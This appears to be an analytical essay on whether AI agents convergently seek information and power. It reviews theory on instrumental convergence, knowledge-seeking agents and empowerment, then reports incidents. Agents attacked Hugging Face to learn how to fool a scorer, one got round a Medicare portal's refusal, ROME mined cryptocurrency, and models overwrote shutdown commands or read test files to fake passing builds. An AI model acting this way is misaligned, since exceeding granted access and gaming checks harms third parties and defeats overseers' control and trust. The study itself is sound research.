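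These results all depend on treating goals as random, which is a way of representing our ignorance. Developers don't pick goals at random, and Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise says that the strength of the convergence thesis depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

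An agent might avoid seeking information because it dislikes prying in itself. Tarsney considers a parallel case, an agent averse to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so agents may still tend to seek power, though we can't be certain that any particular one will. But a developer who has trained a system to respect people's privacy does know something about its preferences, so an aversion to prying and an attraction to it are no longer equally likely.

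Earlier theorems about power make stronger assumptions. In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved results about agents that move forever among a fixed set of states and collect a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. According to Tarsney, Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind don't show what they are supposed to show and don't strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe. Tarsney himself objects that they assume a particular form of goal and a particular kind of environment. They also show little about information, because the agent in the standard version of Turner's setting has nothing to find out. It can always see which state it is in and knows how its actions will change that state.

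Another objection concerns what it means for something to serve a goal. Bostrom's thesis is about things that would increase the chances of an agent's goal being realised, but whether something increases those chances depends on what the agent would have done without it. A tide table improves a walker's chances of crossing a causeway safely if she would otherwise have guessed the time of low tide, but not if she would have followed a local guide. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and concludes that neither supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

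Tarsney's model measures the value of information against the best the agent could expect without it, so the walker with a guide gains nothing from the table. This is consistent with Bostrom's point about expert advice. But this answer works only for agents that maximize expected utility, and Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that a capable agent must do so to avoid being exploited.

### Agents without a single goal

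Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea that a single goal determines everything an intelligent agent does. Evolution gave animals many separate ways of judging what is good or bad for them, such as pain, fear and the taste of bitter fruit. These often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint but remembers their diet when less hungry. Heylighen thinks such conflicts are useful because each value stops the others from being taken to extremes.

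He also argues that a single-minded optimiser could not work in the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. Even in chess, 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would give about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. An agent that tried to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list, including termites, rust, lightning and software bugs. Real agents cope because their values direct their attention to what is relevant before they start to reason.

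Chess also shows the limits of this argument. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves. Heylighen himself describes the rules of thumb that make such searches manageable. An agent could also use rules of thumb to pursue a single goal, and "find out more before you act" would often be a good one.

Heylighen's own account also allows for agents that look for information. Animals watch for danger and food. Language models, on his view, take their goals from their users and choose next steps that are plausible given the human writing they have learned from. Looking something up is among the most plausible steps in that writing. But his account does undermine the idea that an intelligent agent would want to know everything that might conceivably help it.

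### When an agent would stop

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares instrumental goals to fuel. Drivers have many different destinations, but almost all of them need to refuel sometimes. The comparison helps to explain why agents with different goals might want the same thing. It doesn't show that they would want as much of it as possible, because drivers stop refuelling once the tank is full.

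Bostrom argues that even an agent with a bounded task might not stop once the task is done. For example, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. He presents this as a case of unlimited resource acquisition, but the agent would be using the resources to get information.

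Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the batch. If there is a fault, each test has a 90% chance of finding it, and the agent then fixes it. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the first test is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. All possible tests together are worth at most 0.01. If testing doesn't reduce the agent's payoff and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. If each test reduces the payoff by even 0.0001, the agent stops after two.

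An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible can gain much more from information than an agent with a bounded goal. Suppose it discovers how to make 1% more paperclips from the same wire. If it makes 1,000 tonnes a year, the discovery adds 10 tonnes, and if it makes a million, the discovery adds 10,000. Since information is non-rival, the agent can use the same discovery in every factory it owns. However, a bounded agent whose tests use no resources might keep seeking information for longer than an open-ended agent whose research uses them up.

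Bostrom thinks an agent could gather an extremely large amount of physical resources before it had reason to stop. If it could build self-replicating space probes, gathering more material would take almost no effort, so it might continue even if each addition helped very little. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that planned better uses for the planet's own resources. However, his argument assumes the agent has no serious rivals. He notes that agents without easy ways of getting resources, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find it worthwhile to get more.

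He makes a similarly limited claim about thinking ability. If an agent has a fairly unbounded goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, he expects it to value improving its own mind very highly. This claim is closer to premise 2 than anything he says about agents in general, but it concerns the ability to reason, which an agent can improve without making new observations.

### Information beside energy, money and survival

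An agent may put survival before information, because a dead agent can't use what it knows. In Tarsney's model, a destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, and it could usually have had much the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. But Bostrom notes that a software agent that can copy itself may not care much about any particular copy. It could send a copy into a volcano to transmit temperature readings until the copy melted, and accept the loss in exchange for the readings.

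Tarsney suggests that more of an all-purpose resource, such as money or energy, could improve an agent's chances whatever it wanted, and a random agent would almost certainly take that sort of gain. He admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation. But his argument for information guarantees only that it won't reduce the agent's options. If either money or information has the better claim to be useful for every goal, it is probably money.

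Omohundro's "resource balance principle" can be used to compare them. He expects a system to divide its resources so that spending a little more on any part of itself would add the same expected utility. If spending more on one part would add more than spending on the rest, the system should move resources to that part. Suppose the chess robot can afford four purchases, and books and processors cost the same. The table shows how many extra games it would win with each purchase.

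| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Processors | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The robot would win 10 more games with four books and 12 more with four processors, but 18 more with two of each. It should buy a book first, because that adds the most. If it could afford a fifth purchase, it should buy a processor, which would add two games, while another book would add only one. A robot that already owned those three books should spend all its money on processors.

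## Agents whose only goal is to learn

The chess robot buys books because they help it win games. An agent could instead want information for its own sake, and premise 1 would then be true of it by definition. Computer scientists have designed several such agents in theory, and some would spend their time doing things that few people would call learning.

Most of these designs build on AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It starts by giving some probability to every environment a computer program could simulate, with shorter programs counting for more, and updates by conditionalization as observations come in. It always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely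 many programs. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as the most intelligent agent according to a formal measure of intelligence.

Somebody has to choose AIXI's rewards. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) removes these rewards and proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world.

### Surprise and information gain

Orseau's 2011 agent gets its utility from surprise. Before each observation, it works out how likely every possible result is, averaging over all the environments it hasn't ruled out. If it gave probability p to the result it sees, its utility is log₂(1/p). A result with a probability of 1/1,024, for example, gives it a utility of ten bits. The average utility over all possible results is the Shannon entropy, so the agent looks for observations with high entropy.

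Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain, which concerns the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in:

Information gain = entropy of those beliefs before the observation − entropy after it

Another common definition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones. For each environment, we take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms, weighting each by the environment's new probability. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines knowledge-seeking this way and traces it to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995.

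The two definitions can give different values for a single observation. If an agent is 90% sure of something and a result brings it down to 50%, its entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so by the formula above it has lost information. By the divergence, it has gained 0.74 bits, because its beliefs have changed a lot. Averaged over all the results the agent thinks possible, however, the two definitions always give the same number, so an agent that plans ahead would make the same choices with either.

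### A television and twenty switches

Suppose an agent is in a room with a television and a panel of 20 switches. Each switch is wired to light either a red lamp or a green one, and the agent starts with no idea which. The television can show 1,024 different pictures. Either it has frozen on the present picture, or it has lost its signal and shows a picture at random each time the agent looks. The agent thinks these are equally likely. At each step, it can look at the television or press one switch.

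| | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the television | 5.99 | 0.99 |
| Another look, once the agent knows the pictures are random | 10 | 0 |
| Pressing a new switch | 1 | 1 |
| Pressing the same switch again | 0 | 0 |

Expected surprise equals expected information gain plus average noise, which is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. In the first row, expected surprise is five bits higher than expected information gain because the first look at the television has a 50% chance of involving ten bits of noise.

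An agent that seeks surprise looks at the television first. If the picture changes, every further look is worth ten bits to it and pressing a switch is worth at most one, so it watches the television forever and never finds out what the switches do. An agent that seeks information gain gets nothing more from the television once it knows the pictures are random. It presses all 20 switches, and after that nothing in the room has any value to it because it has nothing left to learn there.

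In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that his 2011 agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". The experiments in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) supported this. The agents that sought surprise stayed beside a source of noise, while the one that sought information gain explored, then wandered at random when it had nothing left to learn.

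The surprise-seeking agent does better in a world without randomness, where only its ignorance can make a result hard to predict. If the television had frozen, the agent would soon have turned to the switches. In a random world, however, it has a reason to build larger sources of noise. A screen with about a million possible pictures would give it 20 bits each time it looked.

Orseau also considers an agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly. It could succeed by jumping into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did. An agent told to maximise information could therefore seek out the television, the switches or a sealed dark room, depending on how its designer had defined information.

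Of these goals, information gain is the closest to what people usually mean by learning. Orseau and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape. The goal would also be hard to satisfy by cheating. An agent that wants reward might take control of the signal that delivers it, but an agent that wants information would learn nothing by tampering with its own sensors, because it already knows what it would make them show. Orseau makes this point in the interview, though he accepts that one could call an addiction to noise a kind of self-delusion.

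Even so, this agent wouldn't always have a reason to acquire much more information. In the room, it starts with 21 bits of uncertainty, so it can't expect to gain more than 21 bits however long it stays. In any world, a finite initial uncertainty limits the agent's expected gain in the same way, although the agent may never reach that limit. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can rule this out by waiting, but it can never rule out every similar hypothesis about later dates.

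### Empowerment

Some researchers have proposed that agents should seek influence over what they will observe. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to this idea, treats the world as a communication channel, like Shannon's teletype line. The agent's action is the message that goes in, and its later observation is the message that comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

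Here A is the action and S is the later observation. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits by which seeing S reduces uncertainty about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's available actions.

Suppose a guard has four buttons, and each opens a different door that he can see. His empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two buttons open the same door, he can produce only three different results, and his empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If all four open the same door, it is zero. It is also zero if he can't see any of the doors, because influence counts only to the extent that the agent can observe it, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) explains.

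Unreliable controls also reduce empowerment. If the guard can only turn a lamp on or off, and the lamp does the opposite of what he chose one time in ten, his empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

In the room with the television, looking at the pictures gives the agent no empowerment, because it can't affect them. The switches give it one bit of empowerment, as long as at least one of them lights each lamp. Once the agent has tried every switch, it can expect no more information gain from them, but they still give it one bit of empowerment. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore stay at the panel after an agent that wanted to learn had finished with it.

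Empowerment also depends on what the designer counts as an observation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. An agent whose sensor recorded only its own position could be fully empowered in an empty field, but if the sensor recorded other people's positions instead, the agent would need some way of moving them.

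### Does curiosity lead to power-seeking?

The usual argument that an agent would seek power is instrumental, since having more control can help it get more reward. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that curiosity alone can also lead to power-seeking. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few. If both offer the same short-term reward, an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, but one that values empowerment would prefer the region with more actions because it offers more chances to discover something useful.

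Their mathematical argument concerns Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. As it learns, its behaviour approaches the best possible behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi show that a standard estimate of empowerment, called variational empowerment, can be split into two parts:

Variational empowerment = empowerment − the gap between the agent's behaviour and the best behaviour

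Learning shrinks the gap to zero, so the estimate rises until it equals empowerment. By this argument, an agent that learns to act optimally also maximises empowerment.

This result assumes that the agent gives the true environment some probability from the start, has unlimited computing power and memory, and can approximate empowerment. The paper states all three assumptions openly and reports no experiments.

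Even with these assumptions, the equation doesn't show that the agent moves to places where it has more control. A surveyor's estimate of the size of a field might start too low and rise to the true figure without the field getting any bigger. To show that the agent seeks out control, Hayashi and Takahashi add that maximising reward often requires it. That may well be true, but it repeats the instrumental argument.

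They also treat reducing uncertainty and keeping options open as parts of the same drive, but the two can differ. Once the agent has tried every switch on the panel, it has no uncertainty left to reduce, though it has as much control over the lamps as before.

A curious agent could still seek power for instrumental reasons. If it had a lot left to learn, it might want telescopes, laboratories and enough energy to run them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. They generalise AIXI to a wide class of goals, including Orseau's surprise-seeking goals, but they don't prove that all these agents would seek power. Hayashi and Takahashi extend their warning to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. The instrumental argument supports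 this warning better than their equation does.

### Equal empowerment, unequal power

More empowerment doesn't always make an agent better able to get what it wants. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by averaging how well the agent could do under many randomly drawn reward functions. The paper describes two situations in which an agent has the same empowerment but different amounts of power.

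In a simple version, a traveller will spend tonight at one of two inns and tomorrow night at one of two ports. In one country, each inn has a single road, and the two roads lead to different ports. In another, each inn has roads to both ports. In either country, she can reach two places tonight and two tomorrow night, so her empowerment is one bit whether we look one night ahead or two.

However, she has only two itineraries to choose from in the first country and four in the second. If she likes the first inn and needs a ship from the second port, she can be sure of getting both only in the second country. If each inn and each port is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to her, her best itinerary is worth 1.375 on average in the first country and 1.5 in the second.

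Empowerment doesn't capture this difference because it measures her influence over where she is at one time. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring her influence over the whole journey might help. This would give her one bit in the first country and two in the second. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, in which a person can also adjust later actions to what they have seen.

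### Agents that have to try everything

A learning agent has to explore, which can be dangerous. Much research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get back to where it was. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption and examine what happens to an agent that explores enough to succeed in any environment.

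They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible in every environment that a computer could simulate. More exactly, the gap between the reward it can expect and the most it could expect from its current position must shrink to zero with probability 1. Because the comparison starts from the agent's current position, an agent that has fallen down a well can still meet the definition by doing the best that anything could do there.

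By the theorem, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent does not keep getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability within some fixed number of steps. The paper's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. The agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, and Cohen and colleagues count losing that ability as incapacitation. They point out that even a pen gives a person the capacity to destroy themselves, so an agent in the real world without any such capacity could do very little.

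The proof depends on showing that the agent has to try everything. Suppose there is a red button that the agent has pressed nine times without result and will never press again. We can describe another environment that is identical to the real one until the tenth press, which brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so it wouldn't press the button again in the other one either, and would keep missing the reward. It would then fail to do as well as possible in an environment that a computer could simulate, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal.

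The agent must therefore keep pressing the button as long as it has the chance. The same reasoning applies to any plan a program could specify. If one of those plans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

This argument depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that nothing the agent can do in the real environment will bring it almost the maximum reward forever. An agent that already had such a reward would lose nothing by leaving the button alone. They add that existing designs for asymptotically optimal agents explore this way even without the assumption.

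The more demanding condition is that the agent must succeed in every computable environment, however far-fetched. AIXI doesn't meet it. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always pays 0.5, while a second action either never pays or starts paying 1 at some unknown time and continues from then on. AIXI initially gives the second action a 25% chance of paying immediately, so trying it once raises the expected value, averaged over time, from 0.5 to about 0.59. If AIXI tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never pay. Trying again would then lower the expected value to below 0.46, so AIXI stops exploring. Likewise, a child who wonders whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never finds out, gives up any chance of being asymptotically optimal.

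The theorem covers agents that want reward, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent that wants only information gain. But some of the agents it covers explore by seeking information gain. One of them, Inq, pursues reward most of the time but is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. A pure information-gain agent has a reason to be more careful to avoid traps, since it could learn nothing more once inside one.

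The theorem applies to every event, including ones that would harm people near an asymptotically optimal agent, such as the flooding of a town. If the agent controlled the floodgate and kept getting chances to cause a flood, it would eventually cause one, even if it had no reason to want one. The townspeople would escape only if the flood became inaccessible first, perhaps because someone had disconnected the gate or the agent had destroyed itself. The theorem gives no timescale, and no practical AI system is guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment. The theorem is therefore a warning to anyone who wants to build a system with that guarantee, but it is little help in predicting what existing systems will do.

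An information-gain agent would be dangerous to people for a different reason. It would be cautious only about losing its own ability to learn. If it could learn something from an experiment that killed bystanders, and would still have plenty to observe afterwards, its goal would give it no reason to avoid the experiment unless it expected to learn more from the bystanders alive.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who could be human. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The tradeoff is that Mentee is not guaranteed to do as well as possible in every environment. Its exploration is also only as safe as its mentor, so they recommend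 using a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

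## What AI agents have done to obtain information and computing power

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, which was running the agents, had given each of them a test to pass, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Unlike Orseau's agents, they weren't designed to value information for its own sake.

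### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on a closed environment to contain the agents.

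Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The people who wrote the test hadn't realised that the flaw specified in these tasks gave no way of reaching the flag. One agent with such a task left a note asking other agents for ideas. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but others found the note and answered. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

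Within hours, the agents had worked out what the flags were without using the flaws. But a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to believe that the scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and some thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier runs that would give them clues.

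The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. An agent with an impossible task therefore needed only the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether the check existed, to pass instead of fail. The agents took private data, credentials and source code from Hugging Face, but found little that helped them with the scorer.

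METR used AI systems to label the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and most gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
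| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning to trick the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records of other runs was the main motive for about 30. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR thinks that learning to trick the scorer mattered more, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. But METR didn't have time to check the labels closely, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The labels also depend on what the agents wrote, which may not fully explain why they acted.

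Like the copy in Bostrom's volcano example, several ExploitGym agents ended their own runs, or risked ruining them, so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. One concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it judged that its chance of passing was already close to zero, even though it still had a very large budget left for its task.

Another agent planned a similar experiment but called it off minutes before submitting its answer. It was already more than 90% sure that its flag was correct. It put the experiment's chance of helping below 5% and the risk of spoiling its run at perhaps more than 20%. Pettigrew recommends this calculation, and here it led the agent not to seek more information.

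The agents also took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They used it to do research on the internet and later as a base for the attack, so they seem to have wanted it more for access to information than for processing capacity. When the agent that wrote the first note was running short of budget, it copied its findings to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent couldn't use the other's processing capacity itself, but the other agent could use that capacity to work on the findings.

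The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because this would be social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access. But such concerns rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway, citing "task impossible, peers doing it".

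### Missing files and the Medicare portal

Since at least May, OpenAI's agents had been looking for information they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI describes an agent that couldn't open the documents it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to reach the internet to get them and failed. Four days later, another agent lacked a file from a protein database and left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, a third agent needed the same file. It searched public sources, then searched Hugging Face using someone else's credentials.

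On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public medical spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. When the portal refused one of its requests, the agent found a way round the refusal.

An OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health portal while the company was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The files it accessed contained aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The agent also visited three other government websites, where it used only public information.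 Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models had "attempted to look up answers" and had taken actions the company did not intend. OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, and the government was still investigating in late September.

These agents had different tasks, but each sought information it seemed to need for its task. The theory of convergent goals predicts this. However, all the agents belonged to one company, and people noticed them because they broke rules. To know how common the behaviour is, we would also need to count the agents that stopped when refused.

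### Mining cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how ROME, an agent for software tasks, misused computing power while an Alibaba-affiliated team was training it by reinforcement learning. A firewall flagged the team's training servers for probing an internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured server. But the alerts kept returning at times when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started these steps itself. It had mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training, although nobody had prompted it to and its task didn't require it.

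The team calls such behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training but doesn't identify any goal that the mining served. Its account also omits the agent's reasoning, the number of episodes and the amount of computing power involved. The agent may have had a use for money, or it may have reproduced something common in the code it had learned from, without any further purpose.

Even if the agent was pursuing a goal, its mining is weak evidence that agents want more processing capacity. The agent used processors the team had already provided, and mining uses up computing power to make money. An agent short of capacity for its own thinking would have had a reason not to use it for mining.

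### Measuring it in experiments

Experiments can count the cases in which nothing happens, but many don't measure information-seeking directly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that researchers often measure power-seeking by whether a model evades human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one study it describes, models working on a set of maths problems sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down halfway through. A model could do that without wanting more information or computing power.

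*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) comes closer. It had seven models act as administrators of a Linux computer and gave them routine jobs, such as finding and stopping the process that used the most processor time. For each job, it defined the minimum access and resources required and looked for anything the model took beyond that. Each model did ten jobs in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs.

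In the four conditions, the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a warning that people would review its work for shortcuts, both, or neither. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 2% of jobs with neither, 1% with the threat alone, and just over 2% in each of the two conditions with the warning.

The judge flagged 51 jobs. People checked these and agreed about 40, or 1.4% of all jobs. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Azarm and colleagues think Gemini's rate partly reflects confusion, because the model often started the next job on its list before being asked.

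One category, resource acquisition, covered hoarding resources, scanning networks and collecting unnecessary data. Its average rate was 0.87% before any correction, but this figure doesn't separate information from computing power. The rate also needs care because GPT-5-mini scored 3.7% in this category but only 0.8% for power-seeking overall, and people checked only the overall verdicts.

As a control, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it could recognise blatant power-seeking, though it might miss subtler cases. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was assessing its own behaviour as well as other models'.

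Models misbehaved more often on longer jobs. The judge flagged 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of jobs that took five or fewer, and the pattern held when the researchers controlled for differences between jobs. No job could last more than 25 turns, whereas many of the ExploitGym agents ran for days.

Some models also looked for information about how the tests worked. Azarm and colleagues counted this as a separate form of cheating. When GPT-5-mini couldn't build a piece of database software, it read the test file to see what it checked, then made a fake program that would pass. Grok 4 Fast never opened the test files in 1,576 commands. It usually gave up on a hard job after four or five turns, before the point at which other models began to cheat.

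### Why they did it

A reader of a Planned Obsolescence blog post by one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. This fits the agents' interest in the scorer and the behaviour of one leading agent, which seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to the programs it had to attack. However, that agent's record ends soon afterwards.

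OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, but "task" is ambiguous here. OpenAI wanted to find out what the agents could do, while the agents were trying to get a passing score. Their behaviour shows how an agent with that goal can come to seek information, but it shows little about agents with other goals, because these agents all had much the same one.

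Wanting to pass also doesn't explain why agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, but their training might. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of this training took place while agents were using an earlier unauthorised message board. If agents that used the board earned higher rewards, training would have reinforced the habit of looking there for help.

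*CheatBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic abandoned the results of a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers that their instructions had never mentioned. The ExploitGym agents were similarly preoccupied with a check that OpenAI wasn't running. But the resemblance doesn't establish the cause, and METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

There is less evidence that the agents wanted information in general. Nearly half of the 100 agents mentioned exploring opportunistically, and one helped another partly for what METR paraphrases as the intellectual value. But most of this exploration could have been part of the search for a passing score. To show a general desire for information, we would need to see agents collect information they had no use for. *Human Values Matter* (2026) makes a similar distinction for resources, counting an act as power-seeking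 when it aims at more than short-term survival requires.

Both the task and the training could plausibly explain the Medicare case, since the agent needed statistics to answer questions and was apparently in training at the time. The mining is harder to explain, because it didn't help with the task and nobody has shown that it earned the agent any reward.

Experiments could help to separate the explanations, because each predicts something different.

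| Experiment | If agents want information generally | If training rewarded a habit | If it is a means to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put irrelevant records behind a restriction | They try to open them | They try if the records resemble ones that paid off in training | They leave them alone |
| Tell them exactly how the scoring works | They keep looking for other information | They may keep investigating the scorer | They stop investigating the scorer |
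| Train a copy without rewarding access to hidden information | The copy still seeks it | The copy seeks it less | The copy seeks it when the task needs it |

More than one explanation could be true. A model might look for hidden information because its task needs it, and keep trying after a refusal because training rewarded persistence. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that investigators try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether it emerged suddenly. That would be difficult for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because METR couldn't run the model itself and OpenAI stopped using it on 25 July.

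### Whether it grows with capability

In Azarm and colleagues' results, power-seeking didn't rise steadily with ability. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most jobs, at least 75% in every condition, and had a corrected power-seeking rate of 1.03%. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 42% to 44% and had a rate of 0.78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much higher rate, but this may be due more to confusion than to skill. Differences in training between the models could also hide an effect of capability.

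GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale both took part in the Hugging Face attack, but the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, did much more. This rough comparison suggests that training matters as well as scale, although it would also explain the difference if OpenAI had run more copies of the research model.

The same inclination to seek information can do more harm in a more capable agent. The spreadsheet agent failed to reach the internet on 8 May, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using what they had learned from one another. To find out whether more capable agents are also more inclined to seek information, researchers would have to compare how often agents try rather than how often they succeed.

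Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Azarm and colleagues, who used older models, found power-seeking in 1.4% of jobs. The agents on the board had often been working on impossible tasks, some for days, and could see hundreds of others cheating. They were also a small and unusual group, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never used the board. The difference between the two rates therefore shouldn't be attributed to capability.

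## Whether processing capacity becomes the scarcest input as intelligence grows

One of the agents that gave up their runs in the Hugging Face attack had processing capacity to spare, but it didn't know how the scorer worked. *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (Simon, 1971) describes the opposite shortage, in which people receive more information than they can process.

Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so a world rich in information is poor in attention. Simon compared this to a world rich in rabbits, which is poor in lettuce. Readers bear most of the cost of information. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) recounts that Simon suggested his friends work out what the New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it. They were usually alarmed by the answer but kept their subscriptions.

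The closest equivalent to attention in an AI system is processing capacity, so Simon's argument supports the processing reading of premise 3, on which records accumulate faster than an agent can process them. But the shortage he describes depends on how much there is to read and how well the reader handles it, and a more intelligent reader may handle it better.

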